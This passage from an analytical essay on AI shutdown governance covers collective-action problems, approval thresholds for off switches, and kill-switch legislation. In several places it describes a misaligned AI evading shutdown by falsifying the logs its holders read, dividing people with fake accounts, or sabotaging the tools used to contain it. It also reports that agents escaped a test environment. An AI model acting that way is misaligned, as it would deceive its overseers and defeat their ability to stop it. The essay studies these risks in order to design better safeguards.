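Outsiders can change a group's decision by putting pressure on its members. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Lau and colleagues report that the board had reversed its position by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Although this decision had nothing to do with a shutdown, a board deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model would be just as small and easy to contact.

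Staff at different companies can weaken this kind of pressure by talking to each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a letter about military uses of AI. Its signatories accused US officials of trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. They argued that this could work only while employees didn't know each other's positions, and wrote the letter partly to make their own known. They described the same problem that the hunters have when both want the stag but aren't sure of each other.

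### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

A much larger group of employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control that pace.

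The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not simply staff opposing their bosses.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

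A signature can be useful even though it commits nobody to anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that companies might need a way to coordinate. As in the stag hunt, people are more willing to act if they expect others to join them, and a public list of names can raise that expectation.

Signing also carried some risk. On the first day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names. Some may have valued their privacy, but others were probably worried about their jobs.

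OpenAI and Anthropic quickly said they welcomed the idea of a slowdown, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI's statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Altman said in an interview that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

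Since then, most progress has been in proposals. Amodei followed his September essay with a second one (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*), which calls for a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year, which they think would probably not be enough.

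In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls the consensus fragile and says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The president, whose government the letter addressed, opposes pacing. The letter's effect is also hard to judge, because the intrusion at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed gave executives other reasons to talk about slowing down.

### Watching the holders

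Public pressure works only if people know what a holder is doing. Voters can't punish a company for failing to test its off switch if nobody can tell whether it has. Somebody therefore has to monitor the holders, and monitoring is itself a collective good, because an effective watchdog makes everyone safer, including people who contributed nothing to it. Leaving the monitoring to others is sometimes called second-level free riding, because people who no longer need to help with the shutdown can still rely on others to make sure it happens.

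Suppose a good watchdog would cost $20 million a year and be worth $1 a year to each of 200 million people. The total benefit would be ten times the cost, but no individual would pay more than a dollar, so at least 20 million people would have to contribute. Persuading them would take an advertising campaign, which somebody would also have to fund. Olson noticed that a group can't pay for propaganda until it has an organisation, and may not be able to organise until its members have heard the propaganda.

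Punishing a holder who fails runs into the same difficulty. Olson argued that members of a latent group have no reason to snub a shirker, since the shirker's contribution would not have changed the outcome. A holder's failure could change it, so people have much more reason to be angry. But one customer who cancels her subscription in protest still loses the service and barely affects the company.

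Watching often takes much less effort than acting, however, and one good watcher may be enough. A newspaper can profit from a story about a reckless company, and so can a rival that wants the company's customers. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate the attack on its systems, and it told the public before OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In Peru, one small cable channel broadcast the tape that brought down Montesinos. The public may therefore be a privileged group when the task is to expose a scandal. Routine checks are less likely to attract volunteers, because a newspaper gains little from reporting that an off switch still works.

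The larger obstacle is access. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July intrusion only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI chose the week they examined. Employees can see more, but they may suffer for speaking up. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier letter in which current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

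Governments could remove some of these obstacles without watching everything themselves. Larsen and Dean want companies to regularly disclose how they use their computing power and to let an independent auditor check the figures. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections, mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress, and kill switches might win enough support in both parties to survive a veto. Such laws would also make the public's free riding less harmful, since taxpayers would fund enforcement whether or not they took an interest in it.

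### Federal groups

Large groups can sometimes overcome free riding by dividing themselves into small ones. Olson observed that people will often do their part to keep the respect of their friends, but only in groups where they know each other. He called a large group made up of such small ones a "federal" group. The central organisation offers the small groups some service, and they in turn use social pressure to get their members to contribute.

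The million computer owners from the earlier example would be easier to organise this way. One owner among a million can ignore a request to clean her machine. If she belongs to an office of twenty people whose manager has to report when every computer is clean, her colleagues will notice that hers is the last. A national agency could then supply software and advice to 50,000 offices instead of a million individuals.

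Small groups might also be harder for an AI to divide. Mythos 5 pressured a maintainer it could contact only online by using fake accounts that vouched for each other. This would be harder to do to colleagues who meet in person and can ask each other what they really said.

But federations take time to build, and social pressure may not hold them together. Olson pointed out that the first American labour unions were small and local, and that viable national unions came more than half a century later. In his view, the most important reason they lasted was that membership was largely compulsory. A federation of offices or neighbourhoods could be valuable if it existed before a crisis, but people could hardly set one up after an AI had started to spread.

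### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided movement

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, tried to work out mathematically how much unity a large movement needs. Their subject is a movement to stop AI from replacing human work, not an attempt to shut down a misaligned AI. They wanted to explain why people whose jobs AI already threatens, such as artists, get so little help from people whose jobs it may threaten later.

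In their model, m is the number of parts the movement has split into, not the number of holders as before, and n is the number of parts its opponent has split into. The two sides fight a series of battles. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and only one part from each side fights at a time. If the opponent's total strength is s times the movement's, the movement wins any one battle with probability

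p = 1 / (1 + s × m / n).

The war works like the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler keeps betting until he reaches his target or loses everything. The movement wins once its victories outnumber its defeats by n, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by m. Splitting up makes each part of the movement weaker, but lets the movement as a whole survive more defeats.

Writing R for s × m / n, the movement's chance of winning the war is

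q = (1 − R^m) / (1 − R^(m+n)),

or m / (m + n) if R is exactly 1. With a united opponent (n = 1), the formula gives these results.

| Parts in the movement (m) | Opponent a quarter as strong | Opponent twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 12% |

The movement does best in two parts against the weak opponent, because each part will probably win its battle and the movement can recover from a defeat. It does best united against the strong one. Park and Tegmark prove that, in general, complete unity gives the movement its best chance if the opponent is strong enough, and every further split lowers that chance.

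Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would choose to unite. Each has to give something up, and any member can veto the agreement. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a member of a movement split into two parts. Against the opponent that is twice as strong, uniting raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points, so she will agree only if what she gives up is worth less than 9.5 to her. If she wrongly believes that the opponent is 20 times as strong, uniting seems to add only about 2.3 points, and she will probably refuse. They call this defeatism. A member may also refuse because she cares little about the future, underestimates the harm, expects to benefit from the opponent's victory, or thinks her side will win anyway.

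This matches what an AI could achieve by making a shutdown seem hopeless, but the main result doesn't carry over as easily. The model assumes that a movement has a fixed total strength divided among its parts. But if any one of five operators can cut the power, each has all the strength needed, so keeping them independent is an advantage however strong the AI is. The model fits better when all five have to act, or when people have to pool money or votes.

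Its other assumptions are also open to question. Real movements can grow without every member's consent, so one person can seldom stop the others from joining together. The Hollywood writers' union won protections against AI in 2023 after a 146-day strike, without first uniting everyone whose work AI might replace. In the 2026 ballot measures, people worried about water, noise or electricity bills voted the same way without having to agree on why.

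Park and Tegmark support their model with historical examples, such as Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which his 38,000 troops separated and beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. They call this evidence preliminary. They chose examples in which dividing the opponent helped one side win, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

### If institutions stop needing people

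The public's influence over the holders may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work. Workers produce most of what the economy sells and earn the money to buy it. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less need to keep people content.

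Each of the three routes would then weaken. Staff could not slow a company down by refusing to work if AI systems could replace them at once. Customers with little income could do little harm by boycotting it. A state that depended on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and Olson had already remarked that states often have ambitions apart from those of their citizens. Outsiders could still watch, but they would have fewer ways to punish any wrongdoing they found.

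Companies would have reasons to speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still. This could happen without any AI seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

The midterms count against the idea that this has already happened, since the side with the most money to spend on AI did badly. People also keep the right to vote when they lose their jobs, and earlier machines took over many tasks without making workers useless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines replaced people in narrow tasks, whereas AI could eventually outperform them at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Their argument is hard to test because it forecasts conditions nobody has yet seen. The staff route is the first to watch, because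 AI companies are automating their own work early. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were already writing most of the code it adds to its software, as Nolan notes.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the number of people able to switch off a dangerous AI might stay the same while their reasons for doing so change. An operator could still cut the power, but it would have little reason to consider anyone's losses except its own.

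## How many approvals a shutdown should need

People can partly choose r, the number of holders who must act to shut down a misaligned AI. A company could give five managers an off switch each, or split one password between them so that nobody can use it alone. It has less choice if the AI runs in three places and nobody can reach them all. Lowering r makes people more likely to stop a dangerous system, but also more likely to stop a harmless one.

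### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose there are five holders. Each has an 80% chance of acting when the danger is real and a 5% chance of acting when it isn't, and they decide independently. If p is the chance that any one holder acts, the chance that exactly j out of m act is

(m choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m−j),

where "m choose j" is the number of ways to pick j holders from m. The shutdown goes ahead if at least r of them act, so its probability is the sum of these terms from j = r to j = m. With r = 3 and p = 0.8, that is 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277, or 94.2%.

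| Holders who must act (r) | Chance of a shutdown when the danger is real | Chance of a shutdown when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | Almost zero |

Requiring a second approval gives up very little here and prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken shutdowns. If the five reviewed a harmless system every week, they would wrongly stop it about twelve times a year if one approval were enough (r = 1), about once a year if two were required (r = 2), and once in 17 years if three were required (r = 3).

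The best number of approvals, r, depends on how common real danger is and how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is real. Moving from r = 1 to r = 2 lowers the chance that a real alarm leads to a shutdown by 0.64 percentage points, and the chance that a false alarm does by 20.4 points. False alarms are 99 times as common as real ones, so r = 1 is better only if missing a needed shutdown is more than 99 × 20.4 / 0.64, or roughly 3,150, times as bad as a mistaken shutdown. By the same calculation, r = 2 is better than r = 3 only if it is more than about 41 times as bad. An AI that might kill millions of people could easily justify r = 1 if a mistaken shutdown meant only a few days without a chatbot, but perhaps not if it meant shutting down hospitals.

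### When one adversary deceives everyone

These figures assume that the holders make their mistakes independently. A misaligned AI could make that assumption false by deceiving all five at once, for instance by falsifying the logs they all read. It might also trick them into stopping a harmless system, such as another AI people were using to look for it.

Suppose each holder's rates are still 80% and 5%, but there is now a 15% chance that a dangerous AI deceives all five, so that nobody acts, and a 4% chance that false evidence makes all five stop a harmless system. Their other mistakes are still independent.

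| Holders who must act (r) | Danger is real: independent mistakes | Danger is real: shared deception | No danger: independent mistakes | No danger: shared deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 85.0% | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 84.8% | 0.12% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 62.8% | Almost zero | 4.0% |

If one approval is enough (r = 1), the chance of stopping a dangerous AI is now at most 85%, however many holders there are. With r = 3, a mistaken shutdown becomes about 35 times as likely, because the three approvals may all rest on the same false evidence. The unanimous rule stops a real danger more often than before, because holders also tend to be right together. If all five always reached the same decision, the choice of r would make no difference.

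The holders' sources of information therefore matter a great deal. A sixth manager who reads the same dashboard as the other five adds almost nothing, while one with a separate source may notice what they have missed. Perez warns that an agentic system can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. He wants public authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see that evidence. They would still have to collect some of it without the AI's help, because the AI could have falsified the logs.

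### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the unilateralist's curse

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in how organisations choose projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator approves it. In a hierarchy, every evaluator must approve it. If two evaluators each approve 80% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, a polyarchy accepts 96% of the good projects and about 10% of the bad ones, while a hierarchy accepts 64% of the good and 0.25% of the bad. A polyarchy works better when good projects are common or worth a lot, and a hierarchy works better when bad projects are common or do great harm.

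A shutdown system can be a hierarchy or a polyarchy, depending on whether stopping the AI or keeping it running needs everyone's approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how launch controllers ask every station in turn before a rocket takes off, and a single "no-go" holds it. Launching is a hierarchy because everyone must agree, which makes stopping a polyarchy, since any station can do it alone. Similarly, if a company let an AI run only while all five managers kept renewing their approval, any one of them could stop it. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this would also make stopping the default when a manager is asleep or undecided.

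Giving everyone an off switch has a drawback. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. Each must decide whether to publish the discovery, and all of them want what is best for the world. But if each follows her own judgement, the scientist most optimistic about publishing determines whether it happens, and she may well be the most mistaken.

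The effect can be large even when the holders are all fairly sensible. Suppose that shutting down a harmless AI would leave the world 1 unit worse off. Each holder estimates the benefit of a shutdown, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and shuts the AI down if the estimate is positive. One holder alone would wrongly shut it down 16% of the time. With five holders, the chance that at least one would do so is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. To bring the chance for five back to 16%, each would have to act only if the estimated benefit was greater than about 0.8.

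Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The holders can talk and decide together, each can discount her own judgement to allow for the curse, or they can all defer to something like a majority vote. All three make an unwise shutdown less likely, but each gives a misaligned AI something to exploit. Talking takes time, holders who distrust their own judgement are easier to fill with doubt, and a vote raises r, the number of approvals a shutdown needs.

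The curse also assumes that people act whenever they think it would do good. In the volunteer's dilemma, holders who would each lose something by acting wait for someone else, so they act too seldom. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator without permission, losing almost nothing by doing so. Such cases seem to be rare, since a study that Perez cites found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But they make it risky to assume that the 80% in the example would stay the same as more people got a switch.

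Which problem is more serious depends partly on who would lose from a shutdown. A company will probably switch off its own product too rarely, while an official who loses little from a shutdown may order one too readily.

### What the law requires

Few laws set out who should have this power. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart.

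The European Union's AI Act is one of the more detailed laws on shutting down AI. It requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state, and organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. But Perez finds that the law does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume. A South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown, but only when a government agency requests one.

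Perez proposes that the law require a working stop at every site where someone could halt an agentic system, which might include the developer's servers, a cloud company and the services that issue the system's passwords. In an emergency, a public authority could also order a stop at the infrastructure level. This would increase m, the number of holders, but one holder could stop the AI alone (r = 1) only if the AI needed every site in order to run. A stop at one site would not be enough to halt separate copies, so Perez also wants backup channels and plans for containing the harm if a stop fails.

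### The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

The most prominent American proposal is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), its main provisions would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so.

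The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the shutdown decision to one person, the Secretary, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must preserve the model's weights. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

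A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, though perhaps not a large enough one. If a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, it brings in over $20 million a day, so the company would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might be a stronger threat.

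The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A popular open-weight model would fall outside it if nobody earned that much from the model. The Secretary can act after an AI interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. The Secretary can also act after any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

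The bill exempts incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary might therefore have had no power to stop it. A lawyer could reply that the bill exempts only tests in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so the unreleased model might still have been exempt.

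On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026) reports that he tried in September to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions and suggesting that a committee study the risks first. Because companies would control the switch, Kennedy's bill would mainly help those that want to stop a system but have no way to, and would do little about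 a company that refuses to stop one.

California is considering, but has not yet enacted, a power for that second case. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its own system, and large developers would have to show they could shut down their own systems. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive sufficient measure and lift the order once the danger had passed.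 The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the company could ask for an injunction.

If California and the federal government both had this power, either could stop a model alone. That would help if one of them was slow or had a reason not to act, but it would also expose developers to the unilateralist's curse. A company might respond to an order about some users by withdrawing the model from everyone, as with Fable, so one state could easily affect the whole world. If all fifty states had this power and each independently had a 5% chance of stopping a given harmless model, the chance that at least one would stop it would be about 92%.

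### An international off switch

Barnett and Scher use "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means that would let governments halt dangerous AI work around the world. They hope it would eventually lead to a long halt on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades. But they argue that even people who oppose a halt should want humanity to be able to order one.

Building the switch and using it require different numbers of countries. A government that can monitor its own data centres benefits even if no other government does the same, because it can stop a dangerous system on its territory. A worldwide halt works only if every country able to build such a system takes part, so r equals m. But if one country can restart alone, the halt lasts only until the most optimistic government decides the danger has passed, which is the unilateralist's curse again. An agreement would have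 to make it easy to stop and hard to restart without the others' approval.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | How many must act | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's duties | Companies at each site, or a public authority in an emergency | One site if the AI needs them all; every site if it has copies at each | The companies and their customers |
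| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security through the company | The company alone, or one official if the company obeys | The company and its customers |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company alone | The company and its customers |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state through the company | The company alone, or the state if the company obeys | The company and its customers, perhaps worldwide |
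| International off switch | Governments with capable developers | All of them, for a worldwide halt | Developers, and anyone who would have benefited from faster progress |

### Who might misuse the switch

Off switches can also be stolen and misused. A criminal could threaten to shut down a hospital's systems unless it paid, and a misaligned AI could shut down the tools people use to contain it. Suppose each of five switches has a 2% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year. If any one switch is enough to cause a shutdown, the chance that someone can misuse the system that year is almost 10%. Requiring two reduces it to about 0.4%, assuming that a thief who gets one is no more likely to get another. But requiring more approvals also makes it easier for an AI to block a needed shutdown, because the AI has to win over fewer switch holders.

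A government that can switch off any AI also gains power over companies it dislikes. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, who expects officials to misuse the power more often than they use it to stop an emergency. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop trying to do better.

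The wording of Lieu and Moran's bill partly supports the first worry. The bill sets no minimum harm for a "loss-of-control scenario", and most AI systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend. An official who wanted to punish a company for supporting the opposition, or to help its competitor, could probably find an incident that qualified. Requiring orders to be proportionate would offer some protection, but the company would have to obey the order while contesting it. The Secretary would also have to explain the order to Congress, which might deter the worst abuses.

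Lieu replies that the government already has a cruder version of this power. He calls the export-control order against Fable and Mythos a blunt instrument, with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a complete shutdown. Perez notes that the government never published that order or stated its legal basis. A law with triggers, reports and appeals could improve on that. But Lieu's bill would leave the older powers in place, so an official who could not satisfy its conditions might still use an export control.

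The same objection is stronger against an international off switch, because a company or a critic could not escape the switch by moving abroad. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, as medium under their preferred plan. They rate it the same if governments leave AI companies mostly alone, and higher if the US government runs a project to build advanced AI first.

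A two-stage system would avoid some of these problems. Any one of the five holders could order a pause of, say, three days, but three of them would have to agree to extend it. If they decided independently and stuck to their first judgements, they would pause a dangerous AI 99.97% of the time and keep it off 94.2% of the time. They would pause a harmless one 22.6% of the time but keep it off only 0.12% of the time. However, an AI that made three holders hesitate would start running again at the end of the third day. Leaving the AI off until three holders voted to restart it would be safer, because a holder who could not decide would then not be helping the AI.

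This only works if even a short pause is safe. Perez points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak its operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a set order. If an AI ran such a plant, no single person should have the power to pause the AI until a backup could take over. Lieu and Moran's bill would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to switch to a backup or an earlier version of the system.
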